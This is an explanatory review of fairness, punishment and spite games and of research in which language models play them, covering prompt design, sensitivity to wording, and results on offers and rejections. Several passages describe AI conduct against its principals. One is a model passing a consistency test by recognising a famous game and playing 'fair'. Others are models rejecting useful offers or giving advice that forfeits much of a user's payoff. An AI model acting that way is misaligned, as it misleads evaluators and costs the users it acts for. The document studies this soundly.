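# How language models behave in ultimatum, punishment and money-burning games

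## The games and what people do in them

Experimental economists study fairness, punishment and malice with small games played for money, usually between anonymous strangers. Being fair or hurting somebody costs a player money, so the experimenter can measure how much people give up to do either. The best known of these games is the ultimatum game, which Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. Since 2022, researchers have had large language models play the same games. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn to continue text from large amounts of human writing.

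Language models are trained on human writing, which is full of bargains, grudges and revenge, and they may have picked up some of the habits it describes. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, conjecture that several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, made generous offers because text on the internet often stresses fairness. Some economists also want to use models as cheap substitutes for human subjects, which makes sense only if the models play as people do. People now let models deal with others on their behalf too, and a model that rejects a poor but useful offer, or pays to get even, does so at its user's expense.

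Economists' benchmark for each game is the choice of a player who cares only about their own money and expects other players to care only about theirs. People depart from this benchmark in every game.

### The ultimatum and dictator games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum, say $10, and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about her own money would accept $2, or even one cent, because rejecting would leave her with nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules allow.

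Real proposers are far more generous. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40% of the sum on average and responders reject 16% of offers. The rejection rate is low because stingy offers are rare. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of ultimatum and dictator experiments, found that most proposers split the money equally and most responders reject offers of a fifth or less.

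The size of the sum being split also affects how people play. Polachek and colleagues took their design from a 2011 experiment in villages in Northeast India, in which Andersen and colleagues raised the sum from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or from under two hours' local wages to about 1,600 hours'. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller share of it and responders became less likely to reject low offers. The change in responders is not surprising, since turning down a tenth of the largest sum meant giving up about a month's pay.

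The way the experimenter asks also affects whether responders accept. Under the "strategy method", the responder says in advance whether she would accept each possible offer, and her answers are binding. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders are less likely to accept when they answer this way.

Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, used the strategy method with 1,762 adults from 15 populations, including wage workers in Accra, foragers in Tanzania and students in the United States. The sum was one day's local wage. Overall, 56.5% of responders rejected an offer of 10%, but fewer than 15% did in five of the populations and more than 60% did in four. The offer that would have earned a proposer the most was 10% in eight populations and 50% in two. In six of the 14 non-student populations, some people also rejected offers above half, and did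 so more often as the offers rose. In two populations, half or more refused the entire sum. There is therefore no single human rejection rate, and the "humans" in studies that compare them with models have mostly been students in industrialised countries.

The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the other player's right to reject. A proposer who gives away $2 of the $10 always keeps the other $8, so a purely self-interested proposer gives nothing. In Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 129 papers, people gave away 28% of the money on average. About 36% kept everything, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave it all away.

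Economists use the game to find out how much of an ultimatum offer is motivated by fairness and how much by caution. People typically offer more when the other side can refuse, so at least some of the 40% is meant to avoid rejection. The gap between 40% and 28% measures that part only roughly, since the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

### Fining an unfair divider

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to lower the payoff of someone who behaved badly. A responder who rejects a low offer punishes on her own behalf. In the third-party punishment game, the punisher is an observer who was not harmed by the bad behaviour.

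In an example from Henrich and colleagues, one player divides $100 with a second player, who has no say, while an observer holds $50 of her own. The divider keeps $90 and gives away $10. The observer can then pay $10 to take $30 from the divider. If she does, the divider ends up with $60 and she ends up with $40, while the second player still has $10. An observer who cares only about her own money never pays, and a divider who knows this gives nothing.

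Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, found that almost two-thirds of observers spent points to punish the divider, and that they spent more the further the gift fell short of half. Their subjects were students in Zurich. The divider had 100 points, the observer had 50, and each point the observer spent removed three from the divider. Dividers who gave nothing lost 42 points on average. Giving less still left the divider slightly better off, because every ten points withheld brought about 8.4 points in fines.

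A further experiment compared outsiders with victims who had the same power to punish. Victims spent about 4.5 points on punishment for every ten withheld, while outsiders spent about 2. The victims' punishment was enough to leave anyone who gave less than half worse off than if they had given half.

Punishment rates also differ widely between societies. Henrich and colleagues found that two-thirds of the observers they tested punished a divider who gave nothing, but the share ranged from about 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania to over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Populations that punished more also gave more in the dictator game. This fits the theory that punishment and generosity evolved together, though a correlation across 14 populations cannot establish it.

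### Punishment in groups

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone, though keeping the money pays the individual more. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter, 2008) used a version in which four players receive 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. A player who contributes one token therefore gets 0.4 back, while the group as a whole gets 1.6.

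Each player ends with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three end with 24 each and the fourth, the free rider, ends with 44. A player always earns the most by keeping all their tokens, whatever the others do.

The punishment version adds a second stage, in which the players see what everyone contributed and can spend tokens to fine each other. Each token spent removes three from the target. If each of the three contributors spends two tokens on fining the free rider, his payoff falls from 44 to 26, below the 32 he would have had by contributing. The contributors' payoffs fall from 24 to 22. Self-interested players never impose fines, because doing so costs them money. Everyone can work that out, so nobody should contribute with or without the second stage.

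*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) tested this on 112 students. The pot worked as above, but each fine took a percentage of the target's earnings, and larger fines cost the punisher steeply more. Each group played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups stayed together, and others got new members every round. The averages below are tokens contributed out of 20.

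| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round of the fixed groups, 82.5% of players contributed everything they had when punishment was possible, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing when it was not. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced fines and dropped as soon as they withdrew them, so the threat of a fine accounted for part of the increase. Players who contributed least relative to the rest of their group received the heaviest fines.

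The reshuffled groups are the better test of whether people punish for their own gain. In a fixed group, a fine may make the free rider contribute more in later rounds, so a far-sighted egoist might seem to have a reason to punish. (Strictly, he has none, because the players know which round is last. Fines are pointless in that round, which makes them pointless in the round before it, and so on back to the first.) When the groups changed every round, the chance of meeting the same three people in the next round was below 0.05%. Contributions still tripled, even though any benefit from a reformed free rider went to strangers.

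Punishment can undermine cooperation as well as sustain it. Herrmann and colleagues ran their game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities and found a good deal of punishment that undermined it. They call this antisocial punishment, meaning costly punishment of players who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in Muscat and Athens, and in some places players fined generous members as heavily as free riders.

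Average contributions with punishment ranged from 29% of the endowment in Athens to 90% in Boston, and cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions (a rank correlation of −0.90). In Melbourne, contributions rose from 4.9 tokens without punishment to 14.1 with it, while in Athens they fell from 6.4 to 5.7. In five of the 16 cities, allowing punishment made no significant difference to cooperation. Antisocial punishment was also heavier where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. These are correlations between countries, based on student samples, so they are weak evidence about whether these social conditions cause antisocial punishment or the reverse.

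Revenge is the best-supported explanation for why players fine someone who has just enriched the group. Players who had been fined in one round did more of this antisocial punishment in the next, presumably because they guessed that the high contributors had fined them. Herrmann and colleagues list other possible motives: a taste for dominance, a wish to finish ahead of the others, and resentment of do-gooders who make everyone else look bad. Some of the fines may even have been well meant, to encourage someone who gave as much as the punisher but could have given more.

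### Destroying money for no gain

The last two games are even simpler. Jeon and Mago (2026) review both and compare their rules in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*.

In the money-burning game, which Zizzo and Oswald introduced in 2001, players first earn some money, and then the experimenter gives some of them an undeserved gift. Players may then pay to destroy part of what others have. If two players have earned $10 each and one receives another $5, the other can pay $1 to destroy $4 of her partner's money. Nobody receives the $4, so they end up with $9 and $11 instead of $10 and $15.

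The joy-of-destruction game, which Abbink and Sadrieh introduced in 2009, involves no gift. The experimenter pairs two strangers with equal expected endowments, and both decide simultaneously whether to destroy some of the other's money. Destruction was free in the original version, but later versions usually charge for it. Suppose each player has $10 and can pay $1 to destroy $5 of the other's money. If only one does, that player ends with $9 and the other with $5. If both do, each ends with $4.

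A self-interested player never pays to destroy in either game. When destruction is free, he has no reason to choose it or avoid it. But people choose to destroy in about 30% of the cases where they can, according to one meta-analysis that Jeon and Mago cite.

Two variations in the rules affect what a destructive choice can mean. In an *open* version, the victim learns who was responsible. In a *hidden* version, chance may also destroy the victim's money, so the victim may mistake the other player's choice for bad luck. A game can also be *two-sided*, where both players can destroy money, or *one-sided*, where only one can and the other cannot retaliate.

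### One act, several motives

The responder who rejects $2 out of $10 could have several motives. She may dislike unequal payoffs, a motive economists call inequity aversion, and would rather both players get nothing than see the proposer get $8 and herself $2. She may be retaliating against him for treating her badly. She may hope to teach him to offer the next person more. Or she may enjoy the thought of him losing $8.

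Only the last of these is spite, which means valuing another's loss for its own sake. A player who wants equality or a better-behaved proposer would be just as happy to achieve that without the loss. Retaliation falls in between, since the retaliator wants the offender to suffer, but only because of what he did.

All of these motives produce the same choice, and the experimenter sees only the choice. But the experimenter can rule out some of the motives by designing a game in which they can't apply.

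| Game | Choice to explain | Motives the rules remove | Motives that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, played once | Rejecting a low offer | Gain in money, now or later | Inequity aversion, retaliation, teaching a norm, spite |
| Dictator | Giving money away | Fear of rejection | Generosity, dislike of being ahead |
| Third-party punishment | Fining the divider | Gain; retaliation for an injury to oneself | Upholding a norm, envy of the divider, spite |
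| Public goods, new groups every round | Fining a group member | Gain from the target's later contributions | Anger at free riders, teaching a norm, inequity aversion, spite |
| Money-burning | Destroying earnings | Gain; punishment for something the target did | Inequity aversion, protest at an unfair procedure, fear of attack if two-sided, spite |
| Joy-of-destruction | Destroying earnings | Gain; inequality; punishment for something the target did | Spite, fear of attack if two-sided |

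The ultimatum game is poor at detecting spite because the most unfair offers are also the cheapest to reject for each dollar destroyed. Rejecting $2 costs the responder $2 and destroys the proposer's $8, or 25 cents per dollar destroyed, while rejecting $5 costs a full dollar per dollar destroyed. A spiteful responder and a fair-minded one will therefore both reject low offers and accept high ones. In the third-party game, taking a dollar from the divider costs the observer the same amount whatever the divider gave. A purely spiteful observer would fine an equal divider as readily as a greedy one, but Fehr and Fischbacher found average fines close to zero at the equal split.

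Envy is harder to rule out in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, because the observer held 50 points and any divider who gave away less than half was richer than she was. *Do humans really punish altruistically* reports an experiment in which victims of unfairness punished but witnesses did not. The witnesses' feelings looked more like envy of the selfish player's gains than moral anger. The paper plausibly attributes earlier findings of third-party punishment to people misjudging how they would feel. This is a real concern for Fehr and Fischbacher's result, because their observers set a fine for every possible gift before they knew the actual one.

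Envy cannot account for everything they found, though. In another of their experiments, two players could each keep 10 points or pass them to the other, and the experimenter tripled any points passed. When both kept their points, each ended with 25 and the observer had 40. Although the observer was ahead of both, five of 24 observers spent points to punish players who had kept theirs. The evidence is thin, because one or two of the 24 also punished players who had passed their points on, but this kind of result in a larger sample would settle whether envy alone explains the punishment.

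In public goods games, it is hard to tell whether players fine free riders to teach them to contribute or to retaliate. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, point to fines in the last round, which have no use within the game because the target has no later round in which to behave better. Those fines could come from retaliation, a dislike of seeing the free rider finish ahead, or spite.

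Jeon and Mago model a player's satisfaction as the sum of five parts: the money he ends up with, the value he places on how it compares with the other player's, the pleasure of destroying, a pleasure that grows with the damage, and the satisfaction of responding to harm that the other player has done or seems about to do. Spite consists of the two pleasures. A game isolates spite to the extent that its rules rule out the other motives, and a one-sided joy-of-destruction game comes closest. Even that game may not isolate spite fully, because some researchers think people destroy in order to have some effect, good or bad, on what happens to others. In one experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, destruction fell sharply once the players had something else to do, which suggests that some apparent malice in the laboratory is boredom.

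## How a game is put to a language model

A language model plays a game by reading a description of it, called the prompt, and writing a reply. The researcher writes the prompt, a program sends it to the model, and the reply counts as the model's choice. No money changes hands, and in one-shot games the other player usually exists only in the prompt.

### One trial from start to finish

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) give the exact wording of a third-party punishment game. They put it to GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

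Each trial opened with an instruction to read the experiment carefully and answer the question, followed by a description of the game. The model is in a group with Participant B and Participant C, and everyone starts with 100 points. B has taken from C, so that C lost 50 points and B gained 30. The model can choose Option A, which removes 30 points from B but makes the model lose one point for every five removed, or Option B, which does nothing. C has no decision to make. Everything else, including any future interaction, is uncertain. The prompt ended with the question of which option the model chooses.

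Option A costs the model six points and leaves it with 94, B with 100 and C with 50. The prompt doesn't use the words "punish" or "unfair", so a model that treats Option A as punishment has inferred that. Envy remains a possible motive, as in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, because B has 130 points before the fine and the model has 100.

Researchers have to convert the model's text reply into a choice. Li and Shirado used text matching when the reply was just "Option A" or "Option B", and used GPT-4o to classify anything longer. Some researchers discard replies that they cannot classify, which can distort a rate if hedged replies or refusals are more common at some offers than at others. Li and Shirado ran 100 trials for each model and game. Nothing carries over from one trial to the next, so every trial starts from the same conditions.

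In a game with several rounds, the researchers have to write the history into the prompt. After each round of a public goods game, Li and Shirado told the model what it had chosen, how many of the other three players had chosen each option, and what it had earned. If the model alone had contributed its 100 points, it would be told that it had earned 50, since the pot was doubled and split four ways. The model then received another 100 points and the same question.

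### From answers to a rate

Researchers can get an acceptance rate without collecting many answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a researcher with access to those probabilities can calculate the rate from them. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) did this for the ultimatum game. Their prompt ended with an unfinished sentence about what the responder decides to do, and they looked up the probabilities of "accept" and "reject". If these are 0.60 and 0.35, with the other 0.05 spread over other words, the acceptance rate is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.35), or about 63%.

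The sum in the denominator is the "validity rate", which is how often the model would give a usable answer. It was 99.5% for text-davinci-002, the most capable model Aher and colleagues tried on this game. They adjusted their prompts to raise this rate before they looked at any results, so that they could not pick the wording that gave the answer they hoped for.

Researchers can instead have the model answer many times and count how often it gives each answer. With enough answers, this gives the same number, as long as the program draws words at the model's own probabilities. Researchers have to do this when a company does not reveal the probabilities, or when the model reasons before it answers, because the final word then depends on reasoning that differs from run to run.

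If a model punishes in 300 of 1,000 trials, the experimenter has estimated that model's probability of punishing under one prompt. The same result from 1,000 different people would instead estimate the share of people who punish. Running more trials with the model makes its estimate more precise, but the experimenter has to test other prompts to learn how the probability changes with the prompt.

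In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B each play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In this game, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. All three models cooperated every time in ten runs of 50 rounds. A standard error calculated from each model's thousand identical choices would be zero, yet cooperation fell to about half or less when the researchers disguised the game and renamed the two options.

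Some researchers try to create a varied population by changing the prompt. Aher and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of names for the proposer and responder. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave each of 1,017 copies of a model the age, gender and psychological test scores of a different human participant. The answers then vary with the prompt and not only by chance, but the variation still comes from one model responding to different descriptions of people.

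### Details of the prompt that change the result

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed their prompt in steps without changing the strategic problem. They removed the game's name, then rescaled the payoffs (doubling each and adding one), and finally replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

| Model | Game named | Name removed | Payoffs rescaled | Options renamed |
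|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 51% | 100% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 89% | 47% |

The three larger models were responding mostly to the word "Cooperate". The smallest model defected when the prompt named the game and otherwise cooperated at least half the time. This looks more like recall of published material on the prisoner's dilemma than a calculation from the payoffs.

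Researchers can use much more loaded wording than this. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, but the options are to cooperate fairly or to exploit the other person for personal gain. Even the fine in a punishment game can be called a "deduction", a "fee" or a "punishment", as in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026).

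Rewording a game sometimes has little effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a public goods game with sanctions as a community project, and Llama-3.3-70B's average contribution rose only from 93.5% to 94.0%. The paper concludes that the models' strategy mattered more than the phrasing. That conclusion is less convincing for o1-mini, the other model tested, whose share of free riders fell from 69.3% to 45.7%.

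The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the program picks each word. At temperature 1 the program draws words at the model's own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely word. At a temperature T between 0 and 1, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A model with a 60% probability of punishing will therefore punish in 60% of trials at temperature 1, 64% at 0.7 and 100% at 0. With the options renamed, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in 47% of rounds at temperature 0.7 and in every round at 0, while Qwen2.5-32B went from 36% down to 8%. These were repeated games, in which an early choice becomes part of the history and can influence every later one. Liu and colleagues found only small differences between temperatures 0 and 1 when DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 played a one-shot punishment game.

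Letting a model reason before it answers can matter even more. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of Li and Shirado's one-shot public goods games when it answered directly, and in 33% when they had it write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating in the named prisoner's dilemma to almost never cooperating.

Li and Shirado addressed the model as "you", so their question was about what the assistant itself would do. Aher and colleagues had it complete a story about, say, Ms. Huang and Mr. Wagner, so theirs was about what a person would do. The names also brought in stereotypes. On average, text-davinci-002 had men accept an offer of $2 out of $10 from women 60% of the time, and women accept the same offer from men 20% of the time.

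A model's choices also depend on the other player. The three larger models in the table cooperated throughout with one another, but when paired with Llama-3-8B, which defected from the start, they responded by defecting too. A one-shot game has no earlier moves to respond to, so the model has only the prompt's description of the other player. Li and Shirado's description, "another participant", could mean a person or a program, and their results may not carry over to a prompt that specifies either one.

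Small details of the prompt can also affect a model's choices. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number substantially changed how often five commercial models cooperated, although in theory it should change nothing. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports that when a prompt came with a suggested choice already filled in, the wording of the suggestion affected choices more than which model was playing. Some prompts, though not Li and Shirado's, also instruct the model to maximise its points. A model that declines to punish after such an instruction may simply be following it.

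### Points that buy nothing

People in these experiments usually take home what they earn. A model can't exchange its points for anything, so a six-point fine has no effect on it outside the game. The closest human comparison is with people who play for imaginary money.

Masclet and Rebière (2023), in *Comparing Real and Hypothetical Incentives in Giving and Money Burning Experiments*, had people play two giving games and a money-burning game, some for real money and others for imaginary money. The working paper, *Do Real Stakes Always Matter?*, describes the players as adult professionals in continuing education. The amounts differed between the two groups, and Jeon and Mago report that real money slightly reduced destruction. But both groups responded in the same direction when the price of destruction or the initial distribution of money changed. If models were like people in this respect,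 researchers could trust the direction of an effect more than a raw punishment rate.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result even for people. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* found that many participants who received standard instructions for imaginary payments still expected real ones. Only telling them that "unfortunately, the money is not real" corrected this, so some "hypothetical" players in past experiments may have thought they were playing for cash. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, also warns against dropping real payments just because average choices look similar without them. An experiment that compares two conditions needs the *difference* between the conditions to be the same with and without real payments.

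The larger problem is that people who imagine losing money know what it is like, and nobody has shown that anything similar constrains a model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models in their study may have enforced fairness so rigidly partly because they had no real stakes. But the human players also had little at stake. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so someone who never paid to punish would have earned 6 yuan over the 60 trials.

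### Preferences about words

Renaming an option also changes what people do. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, argue that economists should stop treating preferences as if they were only about payoffs. The usual view, which includes theories of inequity aversion, is that a choice depends on how much each player ends up with. On that view, two descriptions of the same payoffs should lead to the same choice.

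People often play the same game differently when it is described differently. They cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "community game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street game". Responders in an ultimatum game were more likely to turn down an offer when the option was "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was "reducing the proposer's payoff", and the difference followed their judgements of what was morally right. In *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences*, people burned more of another person's money when they were ahead than when they were behind, but the pattern reversed when an equivalent task was about creating money.

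Wording could affect play in the prisoner's dilemma by changing what players expect of each other, as a defender of the usual view might argue. Someone who hears "community game" may cooperate because she expects her partner to. But expectations can't explain why wording would affect the responder in an ultimatum game, who already knows the offer and exactly what each answer will do.

Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, tried to measure the effect of wording. They collected 61 sets of dictator-game instructions from 12 articles and had GPT-4 estimate how positively people would view keeping everything, giving half and giving everything, as worded in each set. These scores helped predict people's behaviour beyond what the payoffs could explain. The result indicates that GPT-4 had learned many of the moral associations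 that words have for people, which would help explain why a model might respond to wording.

### Does the choice survive a new description?

*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, proposes testing a model on many versions of a game before anyone relies on the model. The evaluator varies the wording, roles and payoffs, and checks whether the model makes the same choice whenever the payoffs are equivalent. Consistent choices show a stable pattern of behaviour. Otherwise, the evaluator may have measured only the effect of a prompt.

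A model could pass a test by recognising a famous game and always playing "fair". Chen and colleagues therefore propose keeping some combinations of payoffs and wording secret, and looking for choices that stay the same even when the payoffs change. They report that GPT-4o's choices held up across different wordings but were also strikingly insensitive to payoffs, which makes their stability weak evidence of a preference about money.

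In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 versions of each of seven games and gave them to two Llama-3.1 models (8B and 70B), Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1-nano. They used some of the versions to fit a formula that predicts each model's choices from the payoffs. They then applied this formula to a new version and compared its performance with that of a formula fitted directly to the new version. They scored the gap in performance from 0, where the two formulas perform identically, to 1.

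Wording mattered most in games that involve fairness or cooperation. The average gap was 0.46 for public goods games, 0.48 for ultimatum games and 0.53 for dictator games, but 0.05 for choices between lotteries. Reasoning before answering narrowed the overall gap from 0.37 to 0.33, but widened it by 0.09 in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did well, but Dong and colleagues tested it on only three games, which did not include the ultimatum game.

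These figures can sound worse than they are. A gap of 0.48 is an upper limit on how much any score between 0 and 1 could differ, on average, between the two formulas. It does not mean that 48% of choices changed. By another measure, averaged across games, knowing which version the model had read explained only an extra 7.6% of the variation in choices when the model answered without reasoning, and 3.4% when it reasoned first. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

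Dong and colleagues treat sensitivity to wording as a fault, because a model acting for someone who cares only about the payoffs should ignore everything else. That standard is reasonable for a model that bargains on a user's behalf, but it is a poor test of whether a model has acquired human dispositions, since people would fail it too. To test this, researchers would do better to give people and models the same pair of descriptions, such as the two ways of wording a rejection, and see whether their choices shift in the same direction.

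## Accepting and rejecting unfair offers

Some models reject low offers in the ultimatum game much as people do, and others accept almost anything. When two economists asked models for the smallest share they would accept, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered about 0.2% on average, and Mistral-7B answered 47%. A single rejection rate for language models would mean very little, because models differ this much and some also change their answers drastically when the prompt changes who is playing.

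### Early results from GPT-3 and GPT-4

Aher and colleagues offered their named characters every whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10. The largest model they used for this game, text-davinci-002, almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, which is close to what people do. Smaller models such as text-ada-001 accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer, so a dislike of unfairness doesn't explain their rejections.

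The names in the prompt also affected how often text-davinci-002 had the responder accept. Pairs of names with higher acceptance rates at one offer, such as Mr. Wagner offering Ms. Huang $1, tended to have higher rates at other offers too, with correlations above 0.9 for offers between $1 and $4. Aher and colleagues take this as a sign that names can stand in for different individuals. But gender alone might explain much of the correlation, because the model had men accept women's low offers far more often than it had women accept men's, with barely any overlap between the two sets of acceptance rates. Some experiments with people have also found men more accepting when a woman makes the offer, but others have not.

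Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, turned the game into short stories about characters with something to share. They tested GPT-3 models of several sizes, including some that OpenAI had instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions. Larger instruction-tuned models were more likely to recommend rejecting a stingy offer, but size made little difference among the models without that training.

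However, Chan and colleagues had to change the rules because they struggled to invent convincing reasons for the proposer to lose his share too. In their version, only the responder loses money when she rejects an offer. If she turns down $2 out of $10, he keeps his $8 and she gets nothing. Neither inequity aversion nor spite can explain this choice, since it increases the inequality and hurts only her. She might still refuse out of self-respect, or a model might just have learned that "reject" tends to follow a description of an unfair offer.

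The models' answers did not clearly depend on whether the story described a single encounter or an endless series of them, though a responder who rejects offers to get better ones later should treat the two cases differently. These results are rough because the stories varied in quality. Crowdworkers wrote some and text-davinci-002 wrote others, and Chan and colleagues estimate that 28% of the machine-written stories their reviewers approved for the dictator and ultimatum games contained errors.

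To get human-like rejections, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, told GPT-4 to impersonate either "a human called Jerry" or a Jerry who cares a lot about fairness. They collected ten answers to each offer out of $10 and trained a small responder program to imitate them. A second program, the proposer, then learned by trial and error what to offer. The responder based on the first Jerry rejected offers below 20%, and the proposer settled on offering it $2. With the responder based on the fair Jerry, the proposer settled on about $5. A responder trained only to earn money accepted every split, and the proposer learned to make unfair offers.

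Coletta and colleagues consider the human Jerry a good match for people, who are less likely to accept offers below $3. It seems slightly too willing to accept low offers by that standard. The fair Jerry is less informative because the instruction practically contains the answer.

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 had learned the self-interested strategy for the standard game, but did not fully carry it over to a version with an extra turn, in which the second player makes the decisive offer. Its written reasoning sometimes explicitly mentioned the ultimatum game, so it may have been recalling a textbook answer. Responders also sometimes accepted large sums immediately even when the split was unfair, much as the villagers did in Andersen and colleagues' high-stakes experiment.

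### Asking models for their minimum

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models without assigning them characters or personalities, to see how they behave when nobody tells them whom to imitate. The models were GPT-5 mini, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained to reproduce the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

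Each model played both roles, with $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 to divide. It played for itself or for a human user, against a person or another AI. It said how much to offer as proposer and named the lowest share it would accept as responder, giving a rationale before its answer. Araujo and Uhlig began with 100 repetitions of each combination but cut this to 50 because the answers varied so little.

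The table shows averages over all of these prompts. The last column shows how the minimum changed each time the sum grew tenfold.

| Model | Share offered | Minimum share accepted | Change in minimum per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | No clear change |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | +2.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | −5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | −6.6 points |
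| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | −4.9 points |
| Mistral-7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | No clear change |

Most people reject offers of a fifth of the total or less. Four of the six models accepted lower offers than a typical human responder would. The other two, which were the smallest, rejected offers that a typical person would accept, but six models are too few to establish a pattern with size.

Three models lowered the minimum offer they would accept as the sum grew, as people do. The models had no real money to lose, so the shift presumably reflects what they learned about how people treat large and small sums, though Araujo and Uhlig's experiment can't confirm that.

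The minimum share a model would accept also depended on who was playing. Llama-3.2-3B accepted no less than half in every situation except when it played for itself against another AI, where it accepted much less. In that same situation, Llama-3.3-70B's minimum rose by about 17 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the sum, while in the other three it fell slightly. Gemma-3-27B's minimum fell most steeply, by about 15 points per tenfold increase, when it advised a person playing against another person. GPT-5 mini's minimum stayed below 1% throughout.

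### Three ways to divide the money

Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' behaviour into three modes. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a proposer keeps nearly everything and a responder accepts nearly anything. In "human mode", a proposer offers a roughly equal split and a responder rejects low offers. In "altruistic mode", which they had not expected, a proposer gives away far more than half.

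The same model can make very different offers when the prompt changes. Llama-3.3-70B offered another AI about 92% of the money when it played for itself, but suggested offering about 20% when it advised a person in the same position. The DeepSeek model offered about half whenever the responder was a person, whatever the sum, but advised people to offer an AI only about 10%. Araujo and Uhlig found that the sum and the players' identities together explained between 84% and 94% of the variation in offers for four of the six models. Offers from the other two, GPT-5 mini and Mistral-7B, were much less predictable.

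They also estimated how much money the proposers gave up. They assumed that a person accepts any offer of at least 25%, and that an AI accepts any offer that meets the average minimum the same model had named for itself in that situation. With $10 to split and a human responder, the proposer can keep at most $7.50. A model that offers $5 keeps $5 and gives up a third of that maximum. A model that offers $2 gives up the full $7.50 because the responder refuses.

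By this measure, the share of the payoff forgone ranged from 8%, when GPT-5 mini played for itself against another AI, to 100% in some situations where a model advised a person. The share was usually larger when the responder was human. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training models to be polite and helpful may have made them too generous to maximise profits.

That explanation fits Llama-3.3-70B, which gave nearly everything away, but it doesn't fit several of the other large losses. GPT-5 mini forgoes about 60% when it plays for itself against a person, because its offers, which average about 18%, are too low for the assumed human threshold. The DeepSeek model's advice to offer an AI 10% earns nothing, because the same model would have rejected 10% in that AI's place.

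The measure sometimes overstates the loss. When GPT-5 mini advised a person facing an AI, it offered around 1% and its own average minimum was just under 1%, yet by this measure it forgoes 96%. This is possible only if most of the offers fell slightly below that average and counted as rejected. The 25% threshold for people is also a simplification, because the populations in Henrich and colleagues' study differed widely in what they would accept.

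### Generosity or fear of rejection

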